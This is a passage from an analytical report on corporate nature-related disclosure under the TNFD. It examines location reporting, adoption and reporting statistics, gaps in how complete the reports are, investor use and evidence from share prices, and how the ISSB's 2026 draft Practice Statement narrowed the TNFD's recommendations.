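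Companies can have good reasons to be less precise about locations. A chocolate maker that has spent years finding reliable cocoa farms may not want rivals to know where they are. A mining company may worry that a detailed map would help thieves find its explosives store. Publishing the coordinates of a rare orchid beside a quarry could lead collectors to dig it up.

None of these reasons justifies leaving a location out entirely. The quarry company could name the district and give the exact position only to a conservation authority. Most factories also have little reason for secrecy, since they have signs at the gate and appear on public maps. The TNFD lets companies omit a core metric if it is commercially sensitive, but it doesn't extend this exemption to locations. In practice, though, the phrase "to the extent possible" makes it easy for a reluctant company to leave locations out.

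The TNFD's 2025 status report includes an analysis of 553 organisations that had made at least one of its recommended disclosures, and about 47% had reported on this one, Strategy D. The rate was 59% among consumer goods companies but only 32% among financial institutions, which depend on their clients for the information. It was 53% in Asia and the Pacific and 41% in Europe. These rates don't measure how precisely an organisation reported, so a list of countries and a list of coordinates might both count.

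Different companies' lists of priority locations may not be comparable either. PRI warned in 2023 that companies might define priority locations in different ways, especially as no single, easily accessible database existed to help them. A company that reports 30 priority locations may do more harm than one that reports five, or it may have searched more thoroughly.

### What the metrics pillar can do without a common unit

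The "metrics and targets" heading carried over easily from climate to nature, but without the measurement that made climate reports comparable. The remaining metrics work best for tracking one place over time. If the drinks company reports how much water the river plant takes each August, alongside the river's flow, readers can see whether the plant is leaving more water for its neighbours. The company can also set a target for that plant, and a lender can ask for an explanation if the company misses it.

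Some comparisons between companies are also possible. The wastewater figures of two paper mills on similar rivers are comparable, especially if both mills measure the same pollutants, but comparing a paper mill's figures with a fish farm's is much less informative.

The metrics and targets pillar can't provide a total for harm to nature as it can for greenhouse gas emissions. A bank can add up its borrowers' emissions, with some double counting, and set a target to halve them, but it can't tell whether a cleaner river in Poland makes up for a cleared forest in Brazil. An investor can't rank a company that uses a lot of water against one that produces a lot of plastic without first deciding how much plastic to treat as equal to a litre of water. The people who build an index make that kind of decision in advance, and its users may not notice.

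One partial solution is to count sites instead of adding up harm. If hydrologists set a safe limit for each river, the drinks company could report that one of its 12 plants exceeds its limit. Investors could add these counts across companies, and each limit would reflect local conditions. But a plant 1% over its limit would count the same as one that drains its river, and the counts would mean little if companies set the limits themselves.

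## How did companies respond?

By October 2026, 836 organisations had promised to report in line with the TNFD's recommendations, and more than 1,100 had published at least some of the recommended information, according to Miljö & Utveckling. That is quick uptake for a voluntary scheme. But most reports cover only part of the recommended information, outside reviewers find that they lack detail, and there is hardly any evidence yet that reporting has changed how companies treat nature.

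### Pledges

An organisation becomes a TNFD Adopter by publicly committing to report in line with the recommendations. The TNFD had 320 adopters in January 2024, when it announced the first group at the World Economic Forum in Davos.

| Date | Adopters |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | 320 |
| Mid-2024 | 416 |
| Late 2024 | 502 |
| July 2025 | 620 |
| November 2025 | 733 |
| September 2026 | 802 |
| October 2026 | 836 |

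The mid-2024 figure is the original 320 adopters plus the 96 new ones that Urquhart reported in *TNFD announces 96 new adopters*. The November 2025 count comes from Goldner's *Future Prospects of the TNFD* (2026), and the September 2026 count comes from Sustainability Online's *TNFD reporting doubles to more than 1,000 organisations* (2026).

The TNFD is gaining adopters more slowly. It added 231 in roughly the year to November 2025, an increase of 46%, but only 103 in the next eleven months, an increase of 14%. Perhaps the most willing organisations have already signed. A pledge to report may also matter less now that many companies report without making one.

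An adopter that hasn't published a report may still be on schedule. The adopters as of July 2025 had committed to start reporting with a financial year between 2024 and 2027, so some had years left. Eco-Business' *‘Harmony with nature’ ethos helps Japan lead uptake of nature-risk reporting framework* describes the 733 organisations as "aligned to" the recommendations, although all they had in common was a commitment to report.

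The sums attached to the pledges measure the size of the organisations, not how much of their business they have assessed. Holder puts the adopters' managed assets at $26 trillion and the market value of the listed companies among them at $10.5 trillion. An asset manager with $1 trillion under management adds the full trillion even if its first report covers a single fund.

### Published reports

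The TNFD's first status report, in September 2025, counted over 500 published reports. The second, a year later, counted more than 1,000 reporting organisations in 56 countries and regions. More than 100 of them had published for a third year.

For the 2025 count, the data company Neural Alpha used AI to search 1.4 million documents from 7,000 companies. About 1,500 companies mentioned the TNFD, but the software classified only 542 of them as deliberately using its recommendations. It then checked those companies' documents against each of the 14 disclosures.

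An organisation still needs to make only one of the 14 recommended disclosures to count as a reporter, so BusinessGreen's *TNFD* (2026) describes the thousand organisations as having published "some level" of aligned disclosure. CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data from companies on behalf of investors and customers, used a different definition and found 7,876 companies whose answers to its questions satisfied at least one TNFD recommendation. Many of them had been answering CDP's questions about water and forests for years and may never have intended to follow the TNFD.

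The TNFD expects more of companies that claim alignment, which should apply all six of its general requirements. In Neural Alpha's sample, only 28% of reporters did so. Under the TNFD's rule, most of the reports it counts as aligned therefore could not properly claim to be.

Adopters and reporters also overlap only partly. The TNFD estimated in 2025 that several hundred reporters had never signed the pledge. If "several hundred" means at least 200, at most about 340 of the 542 reporters were adopters, and at least 280 of the 620 adopters had not yet published anything the search could find. Adopters have therefore not necessarily kept their promises, even though reporters now outnumber them.

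Independent evidence also indicates that reporting has grown. The Business Times reported that, in a National University of Singapore study published in December 2026, 29% of 700 large Asia-Pacific companies made disclosures aligned with the TNFD, up from 13% two years earlier.

### How complete are the reports?

In 2025 the average organisation made 8.7 of the 14 recommended disclosures. The share that made all 14 depended heavily on who was counting:

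| Source | Evidence | At least 5 | At least 10 | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TNFD survey | 182 organisations' accounts of their own reports | 75% | 58% | 36% |
| CDP | 7,876 companies' answers to its questionnaire | 75% | 48% | 16% |
| Neural Alpha | AI analysis of 542 organisations' documents | 87% | 59% | 11% |

All three percentages leave out organisations that made no recommended disclosure at all.

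The survey's 36% is the least reliable guide to what outsiders can read, because organisations chose whether to respond and assessed their own reports. A sustainability manager who has written something under all 14 headings will probably answer that the report covers all 14, even if an outside reader would find that some of the text does not answer the question.

CDP's figure is also limited, because CDP counted a disclosure as made if a company met just one of the criteria matched to it, and because its questionnaire is only partly aligned with the TNFD. Neural Alpha's 11%, or about 60 organisations, is the closest of the three figures to what an investor would find in public. But its sample leans towards large companies, and its software can wrongly count a vague sentence as a disclosure.

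The TNFD concluded from these data that nature reporting was ahead of climate reporting at a comparable stage. The comparison is biased in the TNFD's favour because its rates cover only organisations that had already made at least one disclosure, whereas the TCFD's reviews covered a sample of large companies whether or not they had disclosed anything. If 50 of 100 companies report nothing and 40 of the other 50 describe their board's oversight, the rate for board oversight is 40% by the TCFD's method and 80% by the TNFD's.

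### Why did the average fall?

The average number of disclosures in the 2026 status report was slightly lower than the year before, but still above eight. The average probably fell because new reporters start with fewer disclosures, as we would expect if they were following the TNFD's advice to start small.

The arithmetic fits. The number of reporters roughly doubled, so about half of the organisations in the 2026 count were new. Take 8.4 as an example of a figure that is above eight and slightly below 8.7. If the first 500 organisations stayed at 8.7, the newcomers' average (N) would be:

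(500 × 8.7 + 500 × N) ÷ 1,000 = 8.4, so N = 8.1

If the experienced organisations had improved to 9.2, the newcomers would have to average 7.6. Either figure is plausible for a first report, but Sustainability Online also mentions evidence that disclosure increases over time, which supports the second.

Newcomers could therefore explain the fall, but so could a change in the data. Adding up the rates for individual disclosures in the 2025 report gives an average of 9.4 disclosures for Neural Alpha's sample, 9.3 for the survey and 8.5 for CDP's sample. The average differs by almost one disclosure depending on the source, which is more than it fell. Comparing the same organisations in both years, using the same method, would settle the matter.

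### What companies report and what they leave out

The three sources agree on some of the gaps:

| Recommended disclosure | TNFD survey | Neural Alpha | CDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance A: board oversight | 82% | 72% | 63% |
| Governance B: management's role | 73% | 83% | 71% |
| Governance C: human rights and engagement | 67% | 70% | 66% |
| Strategy A: dependencies, impacts, risks and opportunities | 82% | 81% | 54% |
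| Strategy B: effects on the business | 63% | 77% | 55% |
| Strategy C: resilience under scenarios | 53% | 55% | 60% |
| Strategy D: priority locations | 63% | 47% | 53% |
| Risk management A(i): assessing direct operations | 78% | 82% | 80% |
| Risk management A(ii): assessing the value chain | 63% | 59% | 90% |
| Risk management B: managing the issues | 66% | 90% | 52% |
| Risk management C: link to overall risk management | 60% | 82% | 48% |
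| Metrics and targets A: risks and opportunities | 64% | 45% | 44% |
| Metrics and targets B: dependencies and impacts | 61% | 57% | 72% |
| Metrics and targets C: targets | 51% | 44% | 42% |

In the published documents that Neural Alpha examined, 90% of organisations described how they manage nature-related issues, while 44% set targets and 45% gave metrics for their risks and opportunities. A company can describe a process without knowing much about any particular river or forest, but a target needs a baseline, and a figure for financial risk needs an estimate that someone might later compare with the actual loss.

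What companies disclose about their value chains depends on how they are asked. Only 59% of the organisations in Neural Alpha's sample described how they assess their value chains, compared with 90% in CDP's. CDP's low threshold may account for much of the gap. CDP also sends companies specific questions, often on behalf of their customers, and some companies may have information about suppliers that they provide when asked but don't think to publish.

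The Singapore study's rates for the analytical disclosures were much lower: 18% for Strategy A and 8% for Strategy C, against 86% and 61% in the TNFD's 2025 data for Asia and the Pacific. This is partly because the Singapore study included companies that don't use the TNFD. But that can't explain the whole difference, because even if every company that met the standard were among the 29% aligned with the TNFD, the rates within that group would be only 62% (18 ÷ 29) and 28% (8 ÷ 29).

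The Singapore researchers probably applied a stricter test. For example, a company that named its water risk without saying when it might arise could pass a loose version of Strategy A and fail a strict one. The two samples also contain different companies. Either way, a rate such as 86% is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as an answer.

### Who reports?

More than half of the 553 organisations that the TNFD's 2025 data break down by region were in Asia and the Pacific:

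| Region | Reporting organisations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Asia and the Pacific | 301 | 54% |
| Europe | 170 | 31% |
| North America | 45 | 8% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 | 5% |
| Africa and the Middle East | 12 | 2% |

Japan has the most adopters, with 150 of just over 500 in April 2025, according to *TNFD 提言に基づく情報開示の現状と課題* (太田 and 藤野, 2025), a study for the Daiwa Institute of Research. The Singapore study found that 72% of the 50 largest listed companies in Japan, and the same share in South Korea, made disclosures aligned with the TNFD. The next highest were Taiwan at 58%, Australia at 42%, Hong Kong at 38%, Thailand at 30% and Singapore at 28%. These figures and the overall rate of 29% imply an average of only about 9% for the remaining seven markets.

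Eco-Business reports that TNFD co-chair David Craig credited Japan's lead to an ethos of harmony with nature, but organised support is at least as likely an explanation. Japan's main business federation, Keidanren, convenes the TNFD's national consultation group through its nature committee, together with the insurer MS&AD and Norinchukin Bank, both of which also have seats on the taskforce. The rate among large companies is the same in South Korea, which is another reason to doubt an explanation specific to Japanese culture.

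This kind of support doesn't always work. South Africa also has a consultation group, which its banking association helped convene, and the bank FirstRand has a seat on the taskforce. But WWF South Africa found that no South African bank had formally adopted the TNFD, according to Bizcommunity's *SA's nature risk is mounting, but JSE companies are not keeping pace*.

Few US companies apply the TNFD. *TNFD Releases Inaugural Status Report* (Morrison, 2025) cites research by the consulting firm Governance & Accountability Institute on companies that publish sustainability reports. Among those in the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies, 1% applied the TNFD. In the S&P 500, 2% did, or about ten companies. The next edition of the research, *G&A Releases 15th Edition of Sustainability Reporting Trends* (Governance & Accountability Institute, 2026), found that more companies were aligning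 with the TNFD in 2025, even as the share of the Russell 1000 publishing any sustainability report fell from 91% to 86%.

American companies made up 19% of the companies whose CDP answers met at least one TNFD recommendation, the largest share of any country, compared with 12% for Japan. Most of this information was about water. The low US rate therefore reflects how few companies there use the TNFD's framework, and it understates how many have information about nature to report.

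Financial institutions were the largest sector, with 126 of the 553 organisations. They were also among the least likely to publish targets (22%), since much of what they would need to measure happens at the companies they finance. Only 30% of energy and mining companies described how they assess their value chain, compared with 84% of technology companies. Mine owners may look less closely at suppliers and customers because the most visible damage is at the mine itself.

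### How much did the climate template help?

The TNFD copied the TCFD's structure partly to make adoption easier, and there is some evidence that this worked. In the TNFD's survey, 78% of respondents who had published nature disclosures had combined them with climate reporting. About 40% had only one or two full-time-equivalent staff working on nature reports. Many told the TNFD informally that their climate teams did this work. A small team can do more if it can use an existing report and board committee.

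太田 and 藤野 found a similar effect in the disclosures of 63 listed Japanese companies. Most had reported on governance and on risk and impact management, which the two analysts linked to systems the companies had built for the TCFD. The climate work helped most with these parts of the report, which needed the least new knowledge about nature. For strategy, many companies had used LEAP to identify their dependencies, impacts, risks and opportunities, but few had reached scenario analysis or a transition plan.

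However, companies don't necessarily apply a familiar template to a new subject. In every sector that WWF South Africa assessed, climate reporting was more mature than nature reporting. Most of the companies knew about the TNFD, but none clearly disclosed how it governed nature-related issues.

Reporting on nature can also grow without the TNFD. Engageability's *Key Findings of the TNFD Study 2025* covers the 100 largest Swiss companies. The number that reported nothing on nature fell from 18 in 2024 to 8 in 2025, while the number that referred to the TNFD's recommendations stayed at 15. Regulation is one possible reason, since almost 70% of respondents to the TNFD's survey already faced reporting requirements of some kind or expected to within three years.

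### What a count of disclosures misses

The TNFD warns that its 2025 status report is not a review of quality. Two invented reports show why this matters. Suppose that the imaginary drinks company from earlier sections publishes a strong report and a rival with similar plants publishes a thin one:

| Disclosure | Thin report | Strong report |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | "We depend on water and monitor the risk of scarcity." | The river plant takes 30% of the river's flow in the driest month. Drought could stop production for 30 days, and 400 households already run short in summer. |
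| Strategy D | The company has plants in four countries. | It names three priority plants and their catchments, and explains the threshold it used for water stress. |
| Metrics and targets B | Total water use was 4 million cubic metres. | It gives each plant's water use in August, alongside the flow of the river. |
| Metrics and targets C | "We aim to be a responsible user of water." | It will limit the river plant to 15% of the flow in the driest month by 2030. |

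A lenient count could credit both companies with the same four disclosures, but only the strong report would give a lender enough detail to ask what happens to the company in a dry year, or let a neighbour check the company's account against conditions in their own well.

The accounting firm EY (2025) tried to capture this difference by giving each of 435 companies two scores. "Coverage" measured how many of the recommendations the company published information on, and "alignment" measured how detailed the information was and how closely it followed the TNFD. For governance, companies averaged 87% on coverage and 31% on alignment. For strategy, they averaged 72% and 23%. Alignment was lowest for metrics, at 22%.

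The large gap between the two scores means that companies usually reported something on a topic but left out most of what the TNFD recommends. Governance scored highest on both, but its alignment was still below a third.

EY's *How can reporting shape a nature-positive future?* adds that 93% of the companies referred to nature in their public disclosures, but only 13% had a separate TNFD report or an index showing where to find each TNFD disclosure. Its summary of the results is that only 26% of companies align with the TNFD. That figure is probably the average alignment score, since it falls in the middle of the scores for the separate pillars. If so, it means that a typical company did about a quarter of what the TNFD recommends, not that a quarter of companies did all of it.

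EY sells advice on sustainability reporting, so it has a commercial interest in finding room for improvement. But the Singapore study, which used a different sample and method, found the same weakness in analysis and measurement.

Reviewers also have to decide which parts of the TNFD's guidance matter most. WWF Japan drew up its own list of "TNFD Key Points" to assess 65 Japanese companies' disclosures from 2024, because the TNFD has published a lot of material and priorities can differ. Scores from reviews with different priorities aren't directly comparable.

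Academic researchers have begun to analyse nature reporting with language models. In *Exploring Nature*, published in 2024, Tobias Schimanski and colleagues had experts label 2,200 passages of company text for each of three subjects (water, forests and biodiversity) and trained software to recognise them. They found that companies wrote more about nature if they were in directly affected industries, such as agriculture and utilities, or in places where nature is under particular pressure. This is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that companies discuss nature where it matters. But the software detects only whether a company discusses nature, so it would also count the thin report described above.

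### Selective reporting under the TCFD

Climate reporting has already shown that companies can be selective when they choose what to disclose. In *Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking* (2022), Julia Bingler and colleagues studied companies that had declared support for the TCFD and concluded that this support was mostly cheap talk. The companies tended to report the information that mattered least to investors. The researchers trained a language model called ClimateBERT to sort passages of company reports by the TCFD's four pillars. They found that the companies wrote more about governance and risk management than about strategy or metrics and targets, where a company has to reveal how exposed it is.

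In 2024, the same researchers published a follow-up study of large companies in the MSCI World stock index. They counted a climate commitment as cheap talk if it included no specific action or figure. Voluntary climate disclosure was associated with more cheap talk, and companies with more cheap talk tended to have faster-growing emissions. Only initiatives in which investors pressed particular companies on climate were associated with less cheap talk. These correlations don't show that disclosure makes companies vaguer, since a company under pressure over its emissions may both join more schemes and make more vague commitments.

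Nature reports have a similar pattern. EY's alignment scores were highest for governance and lowest for metrics, and Neural Alpha found processes far more often than targets. A company can leave out an analysis because the results would make it look bad or because it can't do the analysis. The Singapore researchers favour the second explanation. They point out that companies can adapt governance and process disclosures from existing climate, purchasing and risk routines, while analytical disclosures need specific data and cooperation between departments.

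Later reports should help to separate the two explanations. If companies leave gaps mainly because the reporting is difficult, they should fill them as they gain experience. If they are hiding bad news, the same gaps should persist in their third and fourth reports, especially among the companies that do the most damage to nature. About 100 organisations have now reported for three years, which is a large enough group to check this.

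Even that might not settle the matter. Reporting on resilience stayed low for years under the TCFD, perhaps because companies found the analysis hard or preferred not to publish the results.

### Do investors use the reports?

The TNFD's 2025 status report includes a survey of 100 asset managers and asset owners by the magazine *Responsible Investor*, in which 59% ranked nature among their three most important sustainability topics. The 2026 status report gives the same figure and adds that every investor surveyed was concerned about the effects of nature loss on financial markets. People who answer a survey about nature are probably more interested in it than most of their colleagues, so these results may overstate investors' concern.

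The TNFD also asked how valuable the first reports had been for particular decisions. The answers, from 118 respondents, are more informative than a general expression of concern:

| Decision | Valuable or extremely valuable |
|---|---|
| Managing risk | 58% |
| Building a portfolio | 33% |
| Allocating capital | 25% |

The reports were much more useful for understanding a problem than for deciding where to invest. A description of a company's water risk can prompt a fund manager to ask questions, but choosing between two companies requires figures that are comparable across their reports.

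Some investors are also doing their own analysis. The campaign group ShareAction examined 76 of the world's largest asset managers in 2025. It found that 30% had published an assessment of how their investments directly affect and depend on biodiversity, and another 24% had made one without publishing it. Counting published reports can therefore miss some of the work.

Of the 227 companies that answered one question in the TNFD's survey, 63% thought their nature-related risks and opportunities were at least as significant for their financial prospects as those related to climate. The Singapore study looked instead at what companies had published, and found that only 19% treated nature or biodiversity as a medium or high priority, against 72% for climate change. The study's sample of the largest companies in each market is a better guide to business in general than a survey of organisations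 already interested in the TNFD.

### Share prices

*Do Investors Care about Biodiversity?* (Garel et al., 2024) tested whether stock markets take a company's damage to nature into account. It used an estimate of each company's biodiversity footprint, which converts pressures such as land use and pollution into an equivalent area of lost wildlife. Between 2019 and 2022, companies with larger footprints did not on average have higher or lower shareholder returns.

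The researchers then looked at the days around two events, the launch of the TNFD in June 2021 and the Kunming Declaration of October 2021, in which governments promised stronger action on biodiversity. After each event, shares in companies with large footprints lost value relative to others. From October 2021, those shares also began to offer higher returns, which investors demand for holding shares they consider riskier.

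The paper's explanation is that investors had started to expect regulation or lawsuits. This is evidence that the TNFD's launch affected markets, but not that TNFD reports did, because none existed in 2021. Share prices can fall on news of coming disclosures even if those disclosures turn out to be of little use.

Share prices also respond to many things at once, so it is hard to attribute a change to one event. The similar reaction to the Kunming Declaration makes coincidence less likely, but it also suggests that investors were reacting more to the direction of policy than to anything specific about the TNFD. To learn whether the reports themselves affect share prices, researchers would need to compare prices before and after individual companies publish, and check whether they fall more for companies that reveal more serious risks.

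### Has conduct changed?

The most direct evidence of change comes from companies' own accounts. Of 168 respondents to the TNFD's questions about LEAP, 78% agreed that using the method had improved conversations about nature within their organisation, and 65% agreed that managers and the board were now aware of the issues and looking to manage them. An assessment can't reduce harm unless the people in charge hear about it, but the TNFD didn't ask whether respondents had used less water or stopped clearing forest as a result.

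Measures of what companies actually do are discouraging. World Benchmarking Alliance's *From laggards to leaders* (2026) gave 750 companies an average score of 17 out of 100 for their efforts to halt and reverse nature loss. Only about 3% of the companies in EY's study had published a goal of having a net positive impact on nature. WWF South Africa found that the companies it assessed were approving performance targets for action on climate, but none had tied executives' pay to nature.

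These results show that most companies are doing little, but that doesn't mean reporting has failed. Many of the companies in such studies don't follow the TNFD, and only about one in ten TNFD reporters had reached a third year of reporting by September 2026. Results may also take longer to appear, since a factory may need years to replace its water system and a forest may need decades to recover.

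The average score could also be low even if reporters had improved. And if reporters scored higher than other companies, they may already have been more careful with nature before they published a report. A fair test would compare companies that report with similar companies that don't, starting before the first report. For the drinks company, researchers could measure the river's August flow upstream and downstream of the plant for several years before and after its first report, and take the same measurements over the same years at a non-reporting rival's plant on a similar river. They would need to know where both plants are and how much water each takes in August, which the thin report doesn't disclose.

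## What did the international standard setter keep?

The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) kept most of the TNFD's topics but narrowed several of them to effects on the company's own prospects. Its draft of 22 October 2026 covers location, scenario analysis, engagement with affected people and the links between nature and climate, and adds one new metric. A company would not have to follow any of it to comply with the ISSB's standards.

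The ISSB's review was a stricter test of the template than the TNFD's own work, because the TNFD set out to stay close to the climate template, while the ISSB had to decide what investors needed to know about nature that its standards didn't already cover. But the review wasn't fully independent of the TNFD. The TNFD had designed its recommendations to fit the ISSB's baseline, and in April 2025 the two bodies formally agreed to share research and expertise. ISSB staff also surveyed investors from the TNFD's forum, whose members had to sign a statement supporting the TNFD's mission when they joined.

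### How the climate template became a general standard

The ISSB is part of the IFRS Foundation, a non-profit organisation whose older board writes international accounting standards. The ISSB launched at the Glasgow climate conference in November 2021 and issued its first two standards in June 2023. IFRS S2 covers climate and is based on the TCFD's framework, as the advisory firm ISS-Corporate's *ISSB’s Nature Disclosures* explains. IFRS S1, the general standard, requires a company to report every sustainability-related risk or opportunity that is reasonably likely to change how much cash it generates, how easily it can raise money or what that money costs.

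The ISSB made the four pillars the core of both standards. The FSB disbanded the TCFD later in 2023, and the IFRS Foundation took over monitoring companies' climate reports.

IFRS S1 came out three months before the TNFD's final recommendations. It already required companies that followed the ISSB's standards to describe material risks from water shortages, strikes or data leaks under the same four headings, so the ISSB never had to ask whether the headings suited nature.

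IFRS S1 also made the nature project more informative. The ISSB assumed that companies would already be applying both of its existing standards, so it proposed only what those standards left out. Its draft in effect lists the information about nature that companies would not disclose in answer to general questions about risk. The draft includes two of the TNFD's three additions to the climate template, location and engagement. It did not need to include the third, the value chain, because IFRS S1 already covers it.

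### From research to draft

The ISSB began researching nature in July 2024. In November 2025 it decided to write new requirements, which the IFRS Foundation said at the time might be guidance, amendments to the existing standards or a new standard. The TNFD then announced that it would pause new technical guidance and end its technical programme once the ISSB had finished, probably in 2027 (TNFD, 2025).

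In January 2026 the ISSB chose to cover all of nature at once instead of starting with a single subject such as water. It skipped the discussion paper that can precede a draft, and relied on its existing advisory groups instead of setting up a special one. Over the next six months it consulted more than 150 stakeholders, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Due process steps and permission to ballot* (2026). At a meeting in Beijing in April, it decided to propose a Practice Statement. Companies can comply with the ISSB's standards without applying a Practice Statement. The draft is open for comment until 19 February 2027.

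Some of the debate was about vocabulary. The ISSB replaced the TNFD's "environmental assets" with "environmental resources", probably because accountants use "asset" for something a company controls, and a drinks company, for example, doesn't control the river it uses. All 12 board members agreed to that change. But according to the IFRS Foundation's *ISSB Update* (2026), only eight supported defining physical and transition risks for nature, categories the TNFD had taken from the TCFD.

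### What the draft kept and what it narrowed

The ISSB's staff published a list of the TNFD materials they had used, the IFRS Foundation's *Supplement to AP3C* (2026). Together with summaries of the draft by the accounting firm KPMG and by Legal 500, it shows what happened to the main items:

| TNFD item | ISSB proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy C: resilience under scenarios | The same, with a method that suits the company's circumstances | Kept |
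| Integration of nature with climate reporting | Connections and trade-offs between the two | Kept |
| LEAP | An optional way to identify risks and opportunities | Kept as optional |
| Core metrics for exposure to physical and transition risk | How much of the business, in total and as a percentage, is exposed to risks from nature or positioned to gain from opportunities | Kept in a different form |
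| Core metrics for pressures on nature | Companies may consult them | No longer "report or explain" |
| Strategy D: priority locations | Locations relevant to risks and opportunities that could affect the company's prospects | Narrowed |
| Governance C: human rights and engagement | Dealings with affected people that create such risks and opportunities | Narrowed |
| Optional impact test | None | Left out |

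Scenario analysis needed little change because the TNFD's item already concerned the resilience of the company's strategy. The ISSB narrowed the items in which the TNFD had included facts about places and people whether or not they affected the company's finances.

The draft still refers to dependencies and impacts, but mainly as causes of risk. The drinks company would still have to understand how its pumping affects the river to identify its own risk of a shortage. But it wouldn't have to report damage to the river if it saw no likely effect on its prospects.

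### Fewer locations on the list

KPMG expects that some companies will need to break information down by site, because country-level figures can hide the risk. The ISSB's proposal is at least as demanding as the TNFD's in this respect, but it applies to fewer places.

Under the TNFD's recommendations, the drinks company would list three plants. The river plant is both sensitive and financially material, the canal plant is only material, and the reservoir plant is only sensitive. The ISSB's approach would leave out the reservoir plant, because the company thinks that plant's water supply is safe.

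This could matter to investors as well as neighbours. The company could be wrong about the reservoir, and an investor who sees the plant on a list of water-stressed sites can question the company's judgement. If the company lists only the sites it considers risky, the report omits the sites it wrongly judged safe as well as those it was right to leave out.

### One new metric

The IFRS Foundation's *ISSB Nature-related Disclosures*, a one-page outline of the plan, mentions only one new metric, the exposure figure in the table above, which closely follows one that IFRS S2 already requires for climate. Companies could use the TNFD's metrics for the rest of their report, as long as these helped meet the aims of IFRS S1 and didn't conflict with the ISSB's own requirements. Eleven of the 12 board members agreed to this.

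The new metric has a common unit, which the measures of pressure on nature lack. But it gets this by measuring the company's exposure instead of the state of nature. Suppose each of the drinks company's 12 plants is worth $200 million, and the company counts the river and canal plants as vulnerable:

$400 million ÷ $2,400 million = 17%

If the company then drilled a deep borehole and stopped counting the river plant as vulnerable, the figure would fall to 8%. An investor who looked only at the metric would see an improvement, even if the neighbours' wells ran dry.

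Companies that report percentages can also differ in what they count as vulnerable. If two companies have identical plants on the same river, one might count its plant as vulnerable at a lower probability of drought than the other does, and so report a higher percentage for the same exposure.

### Engagement as a source of risk

ISSB staff based their descriptions of Indigenous Peoples, Local Communities and affected stakeholders on the TNFD's glossary, but changed the reason for reporting on these groups. According to the IFRS Foundation, the staff proposed guidance on how a company's dealings with them could create risks and opportunities that affect its prospects.

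The drinks company would have something to report if the 400 households that run short of water campaigned against the river plant's permit, but it might not if they put up with the shortage. KPMG and Legal 500 both describe engagement as a main part of the draft, but neither mentions the human rights policies, lobbying or OECD complaints that the TNFD included in Governance C. Those details had been among the campaigners' main gains.

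### Stricter rules on claiming compliance

The ISSB was stricter than the TNFD about partial compliance. A company can follow some of the TNFD's recommendations and count as a reporter after making a single disclosure. The ISSB decided that a company could claim to comply with the Practice Statement only if it met every requirement in both the statement and the ISSB's standards.

The board also planned to reuse the exemptions in IFRS S1, which let a company withhold commercially sensitive information about an opportunity but not about a risk. The TNFD's exemption for commercially sensitive metrics is not limited to opportunities.

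An investor could therefore learn more from a claim of compliance with the Practice Statement than from a claim to report "in line with the TNFD". The Practice Statement's strictness may also discourage companies from claiming compliance. The ISSB tried to make it easier to start by letting companies leave the previous year's figures out of their first report.

### Why a Practice Statement?

The ISSB's staff compared four ways to issue the same content in the IFRS Foundation's *Form of standard-setting* (2026):

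| Form | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Amend IFRS S1 | Keeps nature alongside other sustainability topics | Countries could end up using different versions of IFRS S1 |
| Amend IFRS S2 | Makes the links with climate clear | Many nature-related risks have nothing to do with climate |
| New standard | Makes nature as visible as climate | Could distract companies and regulators still introducing the first two standards |
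| Practice Statement | Leaves the existing standards unchanged | Companies can ignore it |

The staff recommended the Practice Statement mainly to avoid disruption while many countries were still writing IFRS S1 and S2 into their rules and companies were still learning to apply them. A regulator could make the Practice Statement compulsory, and the ISSB could turn it into a standard later.

A new standard for nature, after the one for climate, might also have led people to expect one for each new topic, and the ISSB had not yet considered how to handle overlaps between topics. A drought, for example, can be both a climate risk and a nature risk.

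In March 2026, some members of the ISSB's advisory forum of national and regional standard setters said that compulsory requirements would make reports easier to compare and provide useful information sooner. The ISSB's staff acknowledged that reports are less certain to be comparable under a Practice Statement, which is voluntary. They also warned that readers might think nature is less important than climate, which has its own standard.

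Two forum members worried that a separate document might encourage companies to report on nature in isolation. The staff saw this risk with both a Practice Statement and a new standard, but thought it manageable because IFRS S1 requires companies to explain how different risks are connected.

The ISSB could have limited the disruption by issuing compulsory requirements with a distant start date and letting companies adopt them early, an option its staff described. Companies would have had about as much freedom in the near term, but they would have known that the duty was coming. With a Practice Statement, a company that doubts the ISSB will ever go further has less reason to start preparing. The choice isn't final, because the consultation asks whether the requirements should become a standard.

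The content would have been the same in every form, so the ISSB was cautious about requiring companies to make the disclosures, not about what the disclosures should cover.

### How optional is nature reporting?

According to the IFRS Foundation, ISSB chair Emmanuel Faber said when the board announced its choice that "providing material nature-related disclosures is not optional", because IFRS S1 already requires them. On this view, the Practice Statement only explains how to meet an existing duty.

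That is true for a company that applies IFRS S1 in full, but regulators often require less. IFRS S1 itself lets companies report only on climate in their first year. The Singapore regulator's draft rules would make the climate standard compulsory and leave S1 voluntary, according to The Business Times' *Acra proposes sustainability disclosure standards for Singapore* (2026).

The UK allows a longer delay. Its new listing rules replace the TCFD's recommendations with UK versions of the ISSB's standards for financial years starting in or after January 2027. But Legal 500's *The UK's New ISSB-based Sustainability Reporting Rules For Listed Companies* (2026) explains that companies can put off reporting on topics other than climate until 2029. Even then, they can choose not to report if they explain why.

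The number of jurisdictions that have adopted the ISSB's standards is therefore a poor guide to how many require nature reporting. S&P Global's *Where does the world stand on ISSB adoption?* (2026) counted 28 adopters by 22 April 2026, including those where the standards are voluntary.

### Turning LEAP into a standard

LEAP may become a formal standard outside the ISSB. ISO already has a biodiversity standard for organisations, ISO 17298. In the TNFD's November 2025 announcement, an ISO official said that this standard puts the LEAP approach into practice. ISO has also proposed a dedicated LEAP standard, which would set out the method itself.

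The benefit would depend on how precise that text was. At present, a company can say it used LEAP after a few database searches. A standard could set minimum steps, such as checking every water-intensive site against local river data, and an outside assessor could then test whether the company had taken them. If ISO set only broad principles, the same company could probably claim to meet the standard without doing more work.

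ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. An ISO standard for LEAP could therefore improve assessments without requiring anyone to publish the results. It would complement the ISSB's draft, which covers what to tell investors and leaves the choice of method to the company.

### What remains of the EU's duties

The European Union's rules are broader than the ISSB's because they require double materiality. The European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) include separate standards for biodiversity, water and pollution. A company in scope has to report under each one if the subject is material, either to the company's finances or because of the company's impact on people or the environment.

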